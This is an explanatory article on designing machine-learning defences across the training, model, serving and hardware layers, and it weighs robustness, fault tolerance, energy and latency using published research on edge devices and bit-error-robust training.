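# Cross-layer security design for machine learning systems

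## What the layers are and why they might be designed together

A machine learning system is software whose behaviour comes largely from data. A training procedure adjusts the numbers inside a model until the model performs some task, and other software and hardware then run the model for its users. Attackers can interfere at each of these layers, and engineers defend each one. Cross-layer design means choosing the settings of several layers together, to meet one set of goals and limits, instead of leaving each layer to its own team. The argument for it is that resistance to attack, energy use and latency (the time a user waits for an answer) depend on several layers at once, so the setting that looks best for one layer alone may be a poor choice once the others are fixed.

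That argument has a logical part, which a little algebra settles, and an empirical part, which depends on how often and how strongly real defences affect one another.

### Layers and stages

The computing stack of such a system has four layers. The training layer consists of the data and the procedure that fits a model to them. The model layer is the finished model, chiefly its weights (the numbers it learned) and the format in which a machine stores them. Engineers often shrink a model at this layer, either by quantisation, which stores each number with fewer bits to save memory, energy and time, or by pruning, which removes weights or whole units. The serving software receives a request, passes it to the model and returns the answer; it may include filters that inspect or clean the input. At the bottom is the hardware, meaning processors and memory. Some processors offer a trusted execution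 environment, a protected area whose contents the rest of the machine cannot read. (Machine learning researchers also use "layer" for a row of units inside a neural network. Here it always means a level of the stack.)

Defences can be grouped by the stage at which they are applied, which may be before, during or after training. A defence applied before training changes the data, one applied during training changes the learning procedure, and one applied afterwards changes the finished model or its inputs and outputs. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) uses these three groups. *Landseer* (Sharma, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2026), which presents a software framework for testing defences in combination, uses four because it separates changes to the finished model from filtering during use. It also lists the inputs and outputs of each kind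 of defence. For instance, a defence before training turns one dataset into another, while a defence during training takes a dataset and a model architecture and produces a trained model.

Defences applied at the same stage can belong to different layers. Quantisation and input filtering usually both come after training, but quantisation changes the model, while an input filter is part of the serving software. Different engineers may therefore be responsible for them.

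### Threats and how engineers measure them

A common reference for the threats is a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST AI 100-2). The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the type of system, the stage of the attack, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly to make the model produce a wrong output. In the usual formulation, the attacker looks for a change δ to the input x, no larger than some limit r, that maximizes the model's error. Researchers have made adversarial examples of road signs by adding black and white stickers. In poisoning, which happens earlier, the attacker inserts or alters training records, or tampers with the model's weights. One form of poisoning plants a backdoor, a hidden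 pattern that makes the model give an output the attacker chose. Backdoor attacks typically need access both to the training data, to plant the pattern, and to the inputs, to present it later.

Other attacks extract information. By querying a model, an attacker may learn whether a particular person's record was in the training data (membership inference) or recover parts of the data themselves. In model theft, the attacker typically ends up with a copy that performs about as well as the original. Vassilev and colleagues point out that theft is often a step toward other attacks, since someone who knows the weights can mount stronger ones. A thief may also use a side channel, which is information leaked by timing, power use or traffic rather than by the output. Researchers have recovered simple neural networks from the electromagnetic emissions of the device running them.

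Bit errors occur in the hardware layer. When a fault or an attacker changes a stored bit, a weight in the model changes too. *Towards an Agile Design Methodology for Efficient, Reliable, and Secure ML Systems* (Dave, Marchisio and colleagues, 2022) lists ageing circuits and variation between chips among the causes of hardware faults. The traditional remedy is to do each computation two or three times and compare the results, which the paper describes as too demanding for neural networks on devices with few resources. So a defence against faults already competes for energy with everything else on the device.

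The NIST taxonomy covers these layers unevenly. Vassilev and colleagues include only attacks that exploit the statistical nature of machine learning, and leave attacks on the underlying platform to ordinary cybersecurity. They add that securing an AI system requires combining both sets of practices, and that how to relate them is still being worked out. Someone designing across all four layers has to do some of that work without a standard to follow.

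Five measures recur. Accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack, so the figure depends on how strong that attack is. Vassilev and colleagues describe a history of defences that did well against weak attacks but failed against stronger ones, and cite one study that circumvented 13 published defences. The remedy is to test with adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Even then, the measured figure is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it.

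The privacy budget, ε, applies to differentially private training, in which the procedure clips each record's contribution and adds noise so that no single record has much influence. For any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of possible results, a private procedure M satisfies

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta,$$

where δ is a small allowance for failure (not the perturbation above). Smaller ε means stronger privacy. The number needs careful reading, because the guarantee describes a worst case. The 2020 US Census release used ε = 19.61, as Vassilev and colleagues report, and e to that power is more than 300 million, so that the formal bound on its own rules out very little. They recommend measuring leakage with actual attacks alongside the theory. They also note that the guarantee covers the training data and offers nothing against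 model theft.

The two remaining measures are latency and energy per inference, where an inference is one run of the model on one input. Both matter for security as well as engineering, because attackers can send queries that increase a system's response time or energy use.

### What NIST says about trade-offs

These measures conflict with each other. According to Vassilev and colleagues, systems optimised for accuracy alone tend to do worse on adversarial robustness and fairness, while systems optimised for robustness may become less accurate and less fair. Their taxonomy also lists tensions between explainability and robustness and between privacy and fairness. They conclude that it may not be possible to maximise all these properties at once, and that a full account of the trade-offs is an open research problem.

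They think that in most cases no mathematically best compromise exists, so they suggest discarding the designs that are plainly bad. A design is Pareto inefficient if another achievable design does better on one measure and no worse on the rest. The remaining designs form the Pareto front, and an organisation has to choose among them according to its own priorities. For the same reason, they want researchers to evaluate any new defence on all the attributes at once and plot it against its rivals. They admit that this takes more resources and often produces no winner, since two designs on the front are each better at something.

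The NIST taxonomy's support for cross-layer design is strong on one point and thin on another. Its discussion of trade-offs covers accuracy, robustness, fairness, privacy and explainability, but not energy or latency. Elsewhere it notes that adversarial training (training on adversarial examples so that the model resists them) takes a lot of computation because the procedure has to generate new examples as it goes. The closest it comes to describing a cross-layer effect is a short passage on quantisation. According to the taxonomy, quantised models inherit the weaknesses of the originals and add new ones, because lower precision amplifies errors and so reduces adversarial robustness. In this case, a choice made to save memory and time changes how well a defence that someone else added during training works.

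### The design problem

Write a for the training choices (which data, which defences), b for the model choices (size, bits per weight) and c for the deployment choices, which take in both serving software and hardware. The designers then face this problem:

$$\min_{a,b,c}\; L(a,b,c)\quad\text{subject to}\quad E(a,b,c)\le E_{\max},\quad T(a,b,c)\le T_{\max},\quad A(a,b,c)\ge A_{\min}.$$

E is energy per inference, T is latency and A is accuracy on ordinary inputs. L is the expected harm from attacks and faults, which one can write as a sum over threats:

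$$L(a,b,c)=\sum_k q_k\,s_k(a,b,c)\,h_k.$$

For each threat k, q is how often it arises, s is the share of attempts that succeed against this particular system, and h is the damage from a success. A robust accuracy of 55%, for instance, means that the model fails on 45% of inputs under that attack. Values for q and h are much harder to obtain. Few organisations know how often attackers will try each kind of attack, and the damage depends on the application, which is why Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend any level of acceptable risk. The formula is more useful for seeing how the decisions affect one another than for computing an answer.

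Separate teams can solve this problem perfectly well under two conditions. The harm has to be a sum of one term per layer,

$$L(a,b,c)=L_1(a)+L_2(b)+L_3(c),$$

and the limits have to split in the same way, so that each team has its own allowance and can use all of it without asking anyone. Let each team find the option with the least harm within its allowance. Any other permitted combination has at least as much harm in every one of the three terms, and so at least as much in total. Nobody gains anything from a meeting.

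The first condition is stricter than it needs to be. If an attack must get past all three layers, and the layers fail independently, then the harm is a product of one factor per layer rather than a sum, but each team still does the right thing by making its own factor as small as it can. Separate work requires only that the ranking of the options at each layer stays the same whatever the settings at the other layers.

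Designing the layers separately can go wrong in two ways. The first involves a shared budget, which is a limit on energy, latency or memory that several defences draw on. For example, the time for the model and the time for the filter add up, and the latency limit applies to the total. A manager could divide the total in advance, but dividing it well requires knowing what each team would do with an extra millisecond. The second involves an interaction, where a choice made elsewhere in the system changes what a defence achieves. In symbols, the gain from replacing one training method with another, L(a,b,c) − L(a′,b,c), varies with b or c. Some interactions are welcome, as when one defence also reduces the risk that another is meant to handle. An interaction is a conflict if it makes a defence clearly weaker than it is alone.

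### An invented example

In this example, whose numbers are invented, a company runs an image classifier that must answer within 10 milliseconds. An 8-bit model takes 9 ms and a 4-bit model takes 5 ms. An input filter adds 4 ms and raises robust accuracy by 8 percentage points. Ordinary adversarial training gives a robust accuracy of 50% at 8 bits and 38% at 4 bits, while a variant that accounts for 4-bit storage gives 47% at either precision. With two precisions, two training methods and the option of a filter, there are eight possible systems.

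| Training | Bits | Filter | Latency | Robust accuracy | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8 | no | 9 ms | 50% | yes |
| Ordinary | 8 | yes | 13 ms | 58% | no |
| Ordinary | 4 | no | 5 ms | 38% | yes |
| Ordinary | 4 | yes | 9 ms | 46% | yes |
| Anticipates 4 bits | 8 | no | 9 ms | 47% | yes |
| Anticipates 4 bits | 8 | yes | 13 ms | 55% | no |
| Anticipates 4 bits | 4 | no | 5 ms | 47% | yes |
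| Anticipates 4 bits | 4 | yes | 9 ms | 55% | yes |

A training team working alone compares its two models at 8 bits and hands over the first, which scores 50% against the second's 47%. The best permitted system is then the 8-bit model with no filter, at 50%. If the teams chose together, they would take the second model, store it in 4 bits and use the time saved to run the filter, which gives 55% at the same 9 ms. The training team chose correctly by its own measure, but the model it rejected was more useful to the company because it left time for the filter.

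This loss occurs only when both failures are present. Without the latency limit, ordinary training at 8 bits with the filter would reach 58%, and the training team would have been right. If the limit stayed but ordinary training kept its 50% at 4 bits, then ordinary training at 4 bits with the filter would also reach 58%, in 9 ms, and the training team would again have been right. An invented example can only show that such a loss is possible. Measurements are needed to establish how large it is in practice and how often it occurs.

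### What a common price can do

A shared latency budget is not always enough reason to design the layers together. Sometimes it is enough to set the same minimum gain for every team, in points of robust accuracy per millisecond of added latency, and let each team decide which defenses meet it.

A fixed exchange rate between points and latency works if the example is changed so that going down to 4 bits loses 3 points whatever the training. At a rate of 1 point per millisecond, the model team chooses 4 bits because the 4 ms it saves count for 4 points, more than the 3 it loses. The deployment team installs a filter that adds 8 points and takes 4 ms, which count for only 4 points. The training team's choice does not affect latency, so it stays with ordinary training. The result is 50 − 3 + 8 = 55% in 9 ms, which is the best permitted system, and no team had to know what the others were considering.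 Any rate between 0.75 and 2 points per millisecond would give the same result.

Engineers of communication networks use this method on similar problems. *Trust-Aware Network Utility Optimization in Multihop Wireless Networks with Delay Constraints* (2016) uses multipliers for the capacity of wireless links and the limit on average delay to split one large problem into three that separate procedures can solve. *Decomposition Principles and Online Learning in Cross-Layer Optimization for Delay-Sensitive Applications* (2008) keeps the layers of a network further apart, with each layer updating its own multipliers and exchanging only messages with the others. Splitting the problem does not make the solution worse there because the problem is convex, which means roughly that a blend of two permitted designs is also permitted and performs at least as well as the average of the two.

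Choices about machine learning models often don't work that way, because bit widths and filters come in whole steps. Suppose 2 ms remain and the deployment team can add a small filter (2 ms, 3 points) or a large one (4 ms, 8 points). At any price below 2 points per millisecond, the large filter is the better choice, and above 2 neither is worth adding. No price leads the team to choose the small filter, although it is the only one that fits. *Opportunistic Third-Party Backhaul for Cellular Wireless Networks* (2013) deals with a non-convex network problem, for which the price method guarantees only an upper bound on the best result. Engineers can still use that bound to judge how far a workable design might be from the optimum.

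A price for latency can divide up a latency limit, but it can't account for interactions between layers, because it gives the training team no information about how quantisation will affect its model. With the original numbers, both training methods produce equally fast models at a given precision, so no latency price can make the training team switch from the model that scores 50% at 8 bits. Moving that model to 4 bits loses 12 points and saves 4 ms, which is worthwhile only at a price above 3 points per ms. The filter is worthwhile only at a price below 2. Between 2 and 3, the teams settle on the 8-bit model without a filter, which scores 50%, as before.

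### The case for separate modules

A drawback of joint design is that the number of combinations to test grows quickly. With ten options in each of four layers, separate teams need 40 trials in total, while an exhaustive joint search needs 10,000. Each trial may involve training a model. Sharma and colleagues got 11 defence tools running in their framework, which produced more than 700 combinations on a small image classifier. They store intermediate results so that combinations that begin with the same steps can share the work. Dave and colleagues observe that existing searches for accelerator designs can take days or thousands of trials, even when they only vary the settings of a single hardware template.

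Modules are also easier to test. If a defence has a known result on its own, an engineer who adds it to a system and gets a different result has a place to start looking for the cause. Sharma and colleagues require such a baseline before they combine defences, but baselines were hard to get. Of the 35 published defences in their survey, 11 had no public code. They set aside four more built for tabular data, and could get only 14 of the remaining 20 to work. Some defences also affected more than one stage. For example, one method that prepares a model before the main training requires a specific kind of later training, so that step cannot be swapped for another.

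A jointly chosen system has this problem throughout. In the invented example, if the company that picked the 4-bit design later buys faster hardware and goes back to 8 bits, its model will score 47%, where the ordinary one would have scored 50%. Jointly chosen systems are also harder to audit, because auditors can check a filter against its specification but may struggle to check a design whose only justification is that it scored best in a large search. Dave and colleagues make a similar complaint about automated hardware search, which typically doesn't show why one candidate beat another, and they propose analyzing bottlenecks to explain the results.

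This narrows the argument for joint design but doesn't defeat it. Designers need to search together only the choices that interact or compete for the same budget, and setting a price on that budget may resolve some of the competition. If hardware protection for the weights doesn't affect how well adversarial training works, the two teams can work separately. Designers can reduce the search this way only if they know in advance which choices are connected.

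### Defences one at a time

Researchers mostly design and test defences one at a time. Sharma and colleagues say that each defence typically addresses a single risk, and that earlier studies of combinations were mainly limited to pairs. Szyller and Asokan (2023), in *Conflicting Interactions among Protection Mechanisms for Machine Learning Models*, describe the field similarly and found that several of the pairs they examined conflict. Shafique, Marchisio and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Energy-Efficient and Secure Edge AI*, write that existing techniques address each challenge individually at different layers, and propose a framework to combine these techniques. In 2022, Dave and colleagues still found it unclear how to integrate security techniques with goals such as latency, energy and resilience to faults. They argue for treating security as a design metric from the start.

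The claim that layers need joint design is therefore about what deployment requires. Researchers usually test one defence against one threat, which is reasonable because such a test takes fewer resources and its result is easier to interpret. But a company that deploys a model faces several threats at once, on one device, with one limit on latency. For most combinations of defences, it will find no published results on whether they conflict, and the absence of a reported conflict may only mean that nobody has run the test.

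## A design framework for small, battery-powered devices

The clearest proposal for combining these defences is a framework that Shafique and colleagues published in 2021. They wrote it for edge devices, such as wearables and cars, which run a neural network close to the sensors instead of sending the data to a distant server. The framework arranges existing techniques for speed, energy efficiency, fault tolerance and security in five steps, from training to use.

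### Why edge devices have so little to spare

Running a neural network on the device shortens the delay, saves the energy of transmitting data and helps keep the data private, as Capra, Bussolino and colleagues (2020) point out in *Hardware and Software Optimizations for Accelerating Deep Neural Networks*. But many of these devices run on a battery or on power they harvest from their surroundings, and a high-end graphics processor would draw far more than they can supply. The networks can also need tens of billions of multiply-and-add operations, each of which requires fetching at least two numbers from memory.

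Any defence has to fit within the device's remaining resources. *Robust Machine Learning Systems*, an earlier survey by Shafique, Naseer and colleagues (2021), argues that edge devices lack the resources for demanding security and reliability measures, even though their surroundings put them at greater risk. Heat and altitude make memory errors more frequent, and an attacker may be able to get at the device or its surroundings. One of the survey's examples of protection is Tesla's self-driving computer, which has two chips so that it can tolerate a fault in one. A small battery-powered sensor lacks the room and power that a car has for such duplication.

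The survey covers attacks and faults mostly one at a time, and lists analyzing the trade-offs between remedies as an open problem. The 2021 framework is an attempt at the next step, fitting the remedies into one device.

### Steps one and two: a model and an efficient chip

The first step produces the model. Designers either compress an existing network or search automatically for a new one that suits the hardware. They also protect the training from tampering, for instance by encrypting the training data or by training several copies of the model and comparing them. Shafique and colleagues give no figures for these protections. The extra work falls mainly on whoever trains the model, so the protections take very little energy from the device's other defences.

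For the search, the framework points to *NASCaps* (Marchisio, Massa and colleagues, 2020), which describes a program for designing capsule networks. In these networks, small groups of units record an object's position and rotation as well as its presence. The program starts with ten random networks. In each round, it makes ten more by splicing together the descriptions of two parents and sometimes altering a setting. It trains the candidates briefly and estimates their latency, energy use and memory use on a particular accelerator chip. The latency estimate is the number of clock cycles multiplied by the length of a cycle (3 nanoseconds). The energy estimate is the energy used by memory accesses plus the processing array's power multiplied by its running time. The program then keeps the ten best candidates, judged by Pareto fronts for accuracy, energy, latency and memory, and repeats for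 up to 20 rounds.

On Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small images of clothing, one of the resulting networks had 79% less latency and used 88% less energy than DeepCaps, an earlier hand-designed capsule network. Its accuracy was 92.15%, against 93.94% for DeepCaps, a loss of 1.8 percentage points. Shafique and colleagues report these savings with a loss of only 1%, but a 1% loss matches that of a different network, which the program found for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. That network had smaller savings of 64% in latency and 52% in energy. All these savings are estimates from a model that Marchisio and colleagues checked against a hardware implementation of the accelerator. The search did not optimize for resistance to attack.

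The second step makes the chip itself more efficient. A capsule network needs a lot of memory for some operations and little for others, so a technique called DESCNet divides the on-chip memory into sectors and cuts power to the idle ones. According to Shafique and colleagues, DESCNet saves up to 79% of the energy and 47% of the chip area compared with standard memory designs.

The two energy savings are measured against different baselines. The first step leaves 12% of the energy and the second leaves 21%, so multiplying them gives about 2.5% of the original energy, but this may understate what the device needs. The Fashion-MNIST network already uses 63% less memory than DeepCaps, so switching memory off may save less energy.

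### Step three: tolerance of faults

The third step protects the system against hardware faults. One of the methods in the framework is FT-ClipAct, which Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019) developed after flipping random bits in the memory that holds a network's weights. Most weights are close to zero. When a flip turns a 0 into a 1 in one of the most significant bits, a small weight becomes a very large one, and the units that use it produce huge outputs that can drown out everything else. The remedy is to treat any output above a threshold T as an error and replace it with zero:

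$$f(x)=\begin{cases}x, & 0\le x\le T\\ 0, & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

To choose T, the designer runs a sample of images through the fault-free network and records the largest output in each layer. The best threshold is below that maximum. A search repeatedly narrows the range to look for the value that keeps accuracy highest over a range of fault rates. The method needs no retraining and no access to the training data, which matters to a company that bought its model.

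At a fault rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, or one flipped bit in two million, clipping raised the average accuracy of AlexNet, an image classifier, from 51.16% to 69.36% on CIFAR-10. Without faults, the network scores 72.8%. The figure quoted in the 2021 framework is an average improvement of 68.92% for a larger network, VGG-16, at a fault rate of 10⁻⁵. This improvement seems to be in percentage points, as it is for AlexNet. If so, it would bring VGG-16 most of the way back to its normal accuracy of 82.8%.

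The later paper *FitAct* (2021), which proposes a rival method, reports that FT-ClipAct lost significant accuracy on VGG-16 and CIFAR-10 at fault rates above 10⁻⁶, a tenth of the rate at which Hoang and colleagues reported their large gain. The two results are hard to reconcile, and they may depend heavily on the details of the network or the fault simulation.

Both sets of experiments used random faults, but an attacker can choose which bits to flip. Dave and colleagues cite work in which four well-chosen flips were enough to fool a network on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under random faults is therefore weak evidence of security against deliberate ones.

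### Steps four and five: the hardware and the inputs

In the fourth step, designers protect the hardware against spying and sabotage. For example, a dishonest manufacturer might add a small malicious circuit, known as a hardware trojan. Designers can look for one by monitoring the chip's power use for anything unusual, but according to the earlier survey, this works only if the trojan draws enough power to show up. They can also compare the circuit mathematically with a trusted reference design, but often none exists. Shafique and colleagues also include defences against timing leaks. They give no figures for how well any of these measures protect the hardware or how much energy and time they use.

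The fifth step deals with adversarial examples once the device is in use, and here the framework relies on cleaning the input. One method, from Khalid, Ali and colleagues (2018), *QuSecNets*, is input quantisation. It reduces the number of brightness levels in an image and leaves the model's weights alone. For a pixel of brightness x between 0 and 1, the output with n levels is

$$y=\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{1}{1+e^{-z(x-t_k)}},$$

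which is a smooth staircase. The thresholds t mark the steps, and z sets how steep they are. A small disturbance disappears unless it pushes the pixel across a threshold. The thresholds can be evenly spaced, or the network can learn them during training.

Khalid and colleagues tested the method with attacks from a standard software library. Accuracy on the altered images rose by 50–96% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and by 10–50% on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs. In the best case, a simple attack by someone who knew the network's weights, accuracy on MNIST rose from 1.48% to 97.51%. The same kind of attack still succeeded much more often on CIFAR-10. Much of the difference is probably due to the images. Most pixels in a scanned digit are nearly black or nearly white, far from a threshold in the middle, while photographs contain many intermediate shades.

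The staircase also makes the tests harder to interpret. Many attacks work by following the slope of the model's error, but the staircase is almost flat between thresholds. Such an attack may fail because there is too little slope to follow, even though a better attack would find a harmful change.

The case for the other method, noise filtering, is weaker still. In *FAdeML*, Khalid, Hanif and colleagues (2018) attacked a traffic-sign classifier, trying for instance to make it read a stop sign as a 60 km/h limit. Filters that replaced each pixel with an average of its neighbourhood undid three standard attacks, though they also reduced the classifier's accuracy somewhat. Khalid and colleagues then built an attack, also called FAdeML, that took the filters into account and succeeded despite them. The 2021 framework cites the paper for the filters' success against the standard attacks and recommends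 using them, although the earlier survey had already warned that filter-aware attacks can break them.

Adaptive attacks have often defeated defences in the same family as input quantisation. The results for input quantisation against standard library attacks do not show whether it would resist adaptive attacks any better.

### Whether the five steps make a system

Shafique and colleagues report no measurements of a device that combines all five steps of their framework. Their figures come from separate experiments on different networks and datasets, so they have not shown their conclusion that the framework ensures high performance and energy efficiency together with correct output under diverse threats.

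A proper test would put one set of defences on one device and measure its accuracy, latency, energy use, and resistance to faults and adaptive attacks. Removing each defence in turn, with the others still in place, would show how much it contributes. Five defences would require only six versions of the system.

The order of the steps is a further weakness. The framework includes a check after steps two, three and four that the system still meets its limits. It mentions no such check after step five, although a filter takes time and can reduce accuracy. Early steps also use the shared budget first, and the procedure has no step for going back to choose a faster network if too little time remains for a later defence.

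Even a complete set of checks would only catch designs that go over a limit. It would miss a defence that had stopped working. Several of the framework's own components could affect one another in this way:

- Hoang and colleagues set the clipping thresholds by looking at the network's outputs on ordinary images. A filter added in step five changes those images, so the thresholds may no longer fit.
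- Quantising the weights in step one changes how large a weight can become when a bit flips, and so how much there is for clipping to do in step three.
- Switching memory sectors on and off in step two alters the chip's power use, which is the signal that designers monitor for trojans in step four. It might also show an outside observer which part of the network is running.

The clearest problem, which can be found without an experiment, is the order of the steps. Khalid and colleagues train the network with the input quantiser already in place, so a designer who adds it at step five has to go back to step one.

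The practical reason for working in sequence is, again, the amount of computation a joint search requires. The NASCaps search took 90 GPU hours to try 690 candidates, and fully training the best 64 took another 682. Adding robust accuracy as a goal would mean attacking every candidate, and perhaps adversarially training each one first. The search also relies on judging candidates after only a few passes through the training data. On CIFAR-10, accuracy after five passes had a correlation of 0.73 with final accuracy, rising to 0.93 after ten passes. The NASCaps experiments did not test whether brief training predicts robust accuracy equally well.

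### Toward a joint search

A later thesis from the same circle of researchers, Marchisio's *Cross-layer optimizations for energy-efficiency and robustness of advanced machine learning architectures* (2023), moves closer to joint design. It develops methods that optimise robustness and energy efficiency together, mainly for capsule networks and for spiking networks, which compute with brief pulses. Marchisio criticises existing techniques for pursuing a single objective or a limited set of them.

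The 2022 methodology by Dave and colleagues changes the hardware step. Designers describe a chip as a graph whose nodes are components, such as memories and arithmetic units, and whose edges are the connections between them. A library lists values for each component's area, energy use, latency, reliability and security. The components include trusted memory and circuits that detect when a calculation has finished too late. The search can therefore reject a chip that is fast but leaks data, whereas the 2021 framework would have optimised it first and tried to secure it two steps later.

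This is an improvement, but adding up values for each component works better for energy than for data leakage. A chip's energy use is roughly the sum of its components' energy use. Leakage can also depend on how the components work together, so two that are safe separately may leak data in combination. Dave and colleagues say that the component values help in formulating a security model for the whole chip, but they do not develop one.

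Much of the methodology still runs in sequence. Adversarial training comes before the hardware search, and some defences for the running system come after it. One of these is defensive approximation, which uses slightly inexact arithmetic in the hardware to save energy and, according to work that Dave and colleagues cite, to make adversarial examples less effective. Another is noise filtering, which they recommend, although they acknowledge in their discussion of event cameras (sensors that record changes in brightness) that an attacker who knows the filter can potentially break it.

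## Training networks to tolerate memory errors

The edge framework deals with memory errors after the network is finished, by treating suspiciously large outputs as faults. A network can also be trained to work with some of its bits wrong. Its owner can then save energy by running the chip's memory at a voltage that would otherwise be too low. Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues have studied this training in two papers. *Bit Error Robustness for Energy-Efficient DNN Accelerators* (2020) considers random errors, and *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness* (2021) adds errors that an attacker chooses.

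### Why low voltage saves energy and flips bits

Chips designed for neural networks hold the weights in small, fast memories next to the arithmetic circuits. Moving data in and out of these memories uses much of the chip's energy. Power varies with the square of the voltage, so lowering the voltage by 10% cuts power by about 19%.

Every memory has a lowest voltage at which it works without errors. Below that voltage, cells that manufacturing left weaker than others begin to fail, and the share of wrong bits grows exponentially as the voltage falls. In the measurements that Stutz and colleagues used, accepting errors in 1% of the bits cut the energy used per memory access by roughly 30%.

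A memory cell that fails at one voltage usually fails at every lower voltage, but the pattern of weak cells differs from chip to chip. The papers therefore use a simple model in which every stored bit flips with the same probability p. An attacker who controls a chip's voltage settings can cause the same kind of error on purpose.

### Why the number format matters

The damage from a flipped bit depends on what that bit stood for. A 16-bit floating-point number has one sign bit s, five bits for an exponent e and ten for a fraction m. Its value is normally

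$$(-1)^s\times 2^{\,e-15}\times\left(1+\frac{m}{1024}\right).$$

A weight of 0.5 has a stored exponent of 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first of those five bits gives 11110, which is 30, and the weight becomes 2¹⁵, or 32,768. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight to about 0.5005, which hardly matters.

An 8-bit integer format limits how far a single bit flip can move a weight. It stores a weight between −q and q as a whole number v, with the weight approximately equal to qv/127. The top bit is worth 128, so flipping it moves the weight by about q, or half the range, and no other single flip moves it further. With q = 1, a weight of 0.5 becomes about −0.5, which is a serious error for that weight. The size of the worst error depends on q, the largest weight that the format has to represent.

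### Choosing a more robust format

Stutz and colleagues began with details of the integer format that engineers usually choose for accuracy or convenience. Their main test network had 5.5 million weights and classified the CIFAR-10 photographs. With one range q for the whole network and 0.05% of the bits wrong, it misclassified 86% of the test images. Giving each row of units its own range reduced the error to 5.5%, because a few large weights in one row no longer widened the range for all the others.

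Separate ranges are already common practice, but with them the network still misclassified 24.8% of images at a bit error rate of 0.5%. Letting each range be off-centre, to fit the weights more closely, raised the misclassification rate to 40.8%. Stutz and colleagues attribute this to the sign bit, which no longer matched the sign of the weight. Storing the values as unsigned integers reduced the rate to 17.0%, and rounding to the nearest integer instead of dropping the fraction reduced it to 11.3%.

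Without bit errors, all four versions were wrong on 4.3% to 4.4% of images, so comparing their ordinary accuracy would barely distinguish them. With bit errors, the best version makes less than half as many mistakes as the usual one.

### Why clipping the weights helps

The second step, weight clipping, keeps every weight within a fixed limit throughout training, whereas the edge framework limits every output. The table gives the share of CIFAR-10 test images that the 8-bit network got wrong.

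| Limit on the size of a weight | No bit errors | 1% of bits wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 32.1% |
| 0.15 | 4.4% | 13.1% |
| 0.1 | 4.8% | 8.9% |
| 0.05 | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| 0.025 | 7.1% | 8.2% |

Scaling down all of a network's weights does not by itself make it more tolerant of memory errors. Dividing them all by ten usually leaves the network's decisions unchanged, and the errors shrink in the same proportion as the weights. Smaller errors therefore don't explain why clipping works.

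Stutz and colleagues give a different explanation. Standard training pushes the network toward high confidence in the right answer, which requires large differences between its final outputs. When no single weight can be large, those differences have to come from many weights.

Suppose a unit has ten inputs, all equal to 1, and should output 1. Without clipping, training might settle on two weights of 0.5 and eight of zero. The number format then has to cover the range from −0.5 to 0.5, and flipping the top bit of any weight, even one that is zero, changes the output by 0.5. If clipping limits each weight to 0.1, all ten weights have to be 0.1. The output is still 1, but the format only has to cover −0.1 to 0.1, so flipping a top bit changes the output by only 0.1.

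To test the explanation, Stutz and colleagues trained networks with a target of 90% confidence instead of 100%. The lower target requires fewer extra weights, so clipping should protect these networks less. With a clipping limit of 0.15 and 1% of bits wrong, the share of misclassified images rose from 13.1% to 29.4%. With a limit of 0.05, it barely changed (7.2% against 7.3%), perhaps because a limit that tight forces the network to use many weights even for 90% confidence.

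### Training with random bit errors

The third step exposes the network to errors as it learns. At each training step, the procedure runs the network once with its correct weights w and once with a copy w̃ in which random bits have been flipped. It then adjusts the correct weights to reduce the sum of the two losses:

$$\min_w\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x;\tilde w),y)+\ell(f(x;w),y)\big].$$

Here f is the network, x an image, y its correct label and ℓ the loss, a measure of how wrong the output is. Flipping bits from the start can stop the network from learning at all, so the flips begin only after the ordinary loss has fallen below a set level. Each training step needs two passes through the network instead of one, but the finished network runs no slower.

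With 1.5% of bits wrong and weights limited to 0.1, this training reduced the share of misclassified images from 12.2% to 8.7%. The successor paper also set a separate weight limit for each row of units, which reduced this to 7.0%. With no bit errors, that network misclassified 4.6% of images, compared with 4.3% for a network trained without weight limits or bit errors.

Earlier researchers had measured which memory cells fail on a particular chip and trained the network around them. This is a very strong form of joint design, but networks trained this way did poorly when the errors changed. Stutz and colleagues trained a network on one fixed pattern with 2.5% of bits wrong, and it misclassified 7.9% of images under that pattern. When they raised the simulated voltage so that only 1% of bits were wrong, all of which had also been wrong in training, it misclassified 14.1%. A version with clipped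 weights misclassified 7.4% of images under its own training pattern but 61.6% when the errors fell elsewhere.

Networks trained on random errors performed much better on real chips. On one chip with about 2.75% of its bits wrong, such a network misclassified 9.4% of images, and the later version with separate limits misclassified 7.6%. The training team needs only an expected error rate from the hardware team, not a map of every chip. The two teams still have to agree on that rate, but one number is much easier to maintain than a joint design for each device.

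The choice of normalisation method also affects how well a network tolerates memory errors. Batch normalisation is a common technique that rescales the values inside a network using statistics from many examples at once. Stutz and colleagues used an alternative that rescales each example separately. With weights limited to 0.1, batch normalisation gave slightly better ordinary accuracy, but with 1% of bits wrong, the network using it misclassified 18.3% of images, against 8.9% for the alternative. A team that measured only ordinary accuracy would therefore choose the method that tolerates memory errors less well.

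### How much energy this saves

The successor paper reports energy savings of about 20% for an 8-bit network and 30% for a 4-bit one. The share of misclassified images rises by up to 0.8 percentage points at 8 bits and up to 2 points at 4 bits. These energy savings are in addition to those from the smaller number format itself.

These percentages are based on the measured energy of memory accesses, so the saving for a whole device will be smaller. If memory used half of a device's energy, for instance, a 30% saving in memory energy would cut the device's total by 15%.

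That memory also holds the input image and the network's intermediate results, and Stutz and colleagues found errors in these much harder to tolerate. A network trained for errors in its weights misclassified 22.4% of images when 0.5% of the input bits were wrong, and 19.8% when the same share of the intermediate bits was wrong. Training for all three kinds of error helped, but the network then misclassified 9.2% of images even without bit errors, twice as many as before. A designer could instead keep the inputs and intermediate results in separate memory at full voltage, but this complicates the chip and gives up part of the saving.

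### When an attacker chooses the bits

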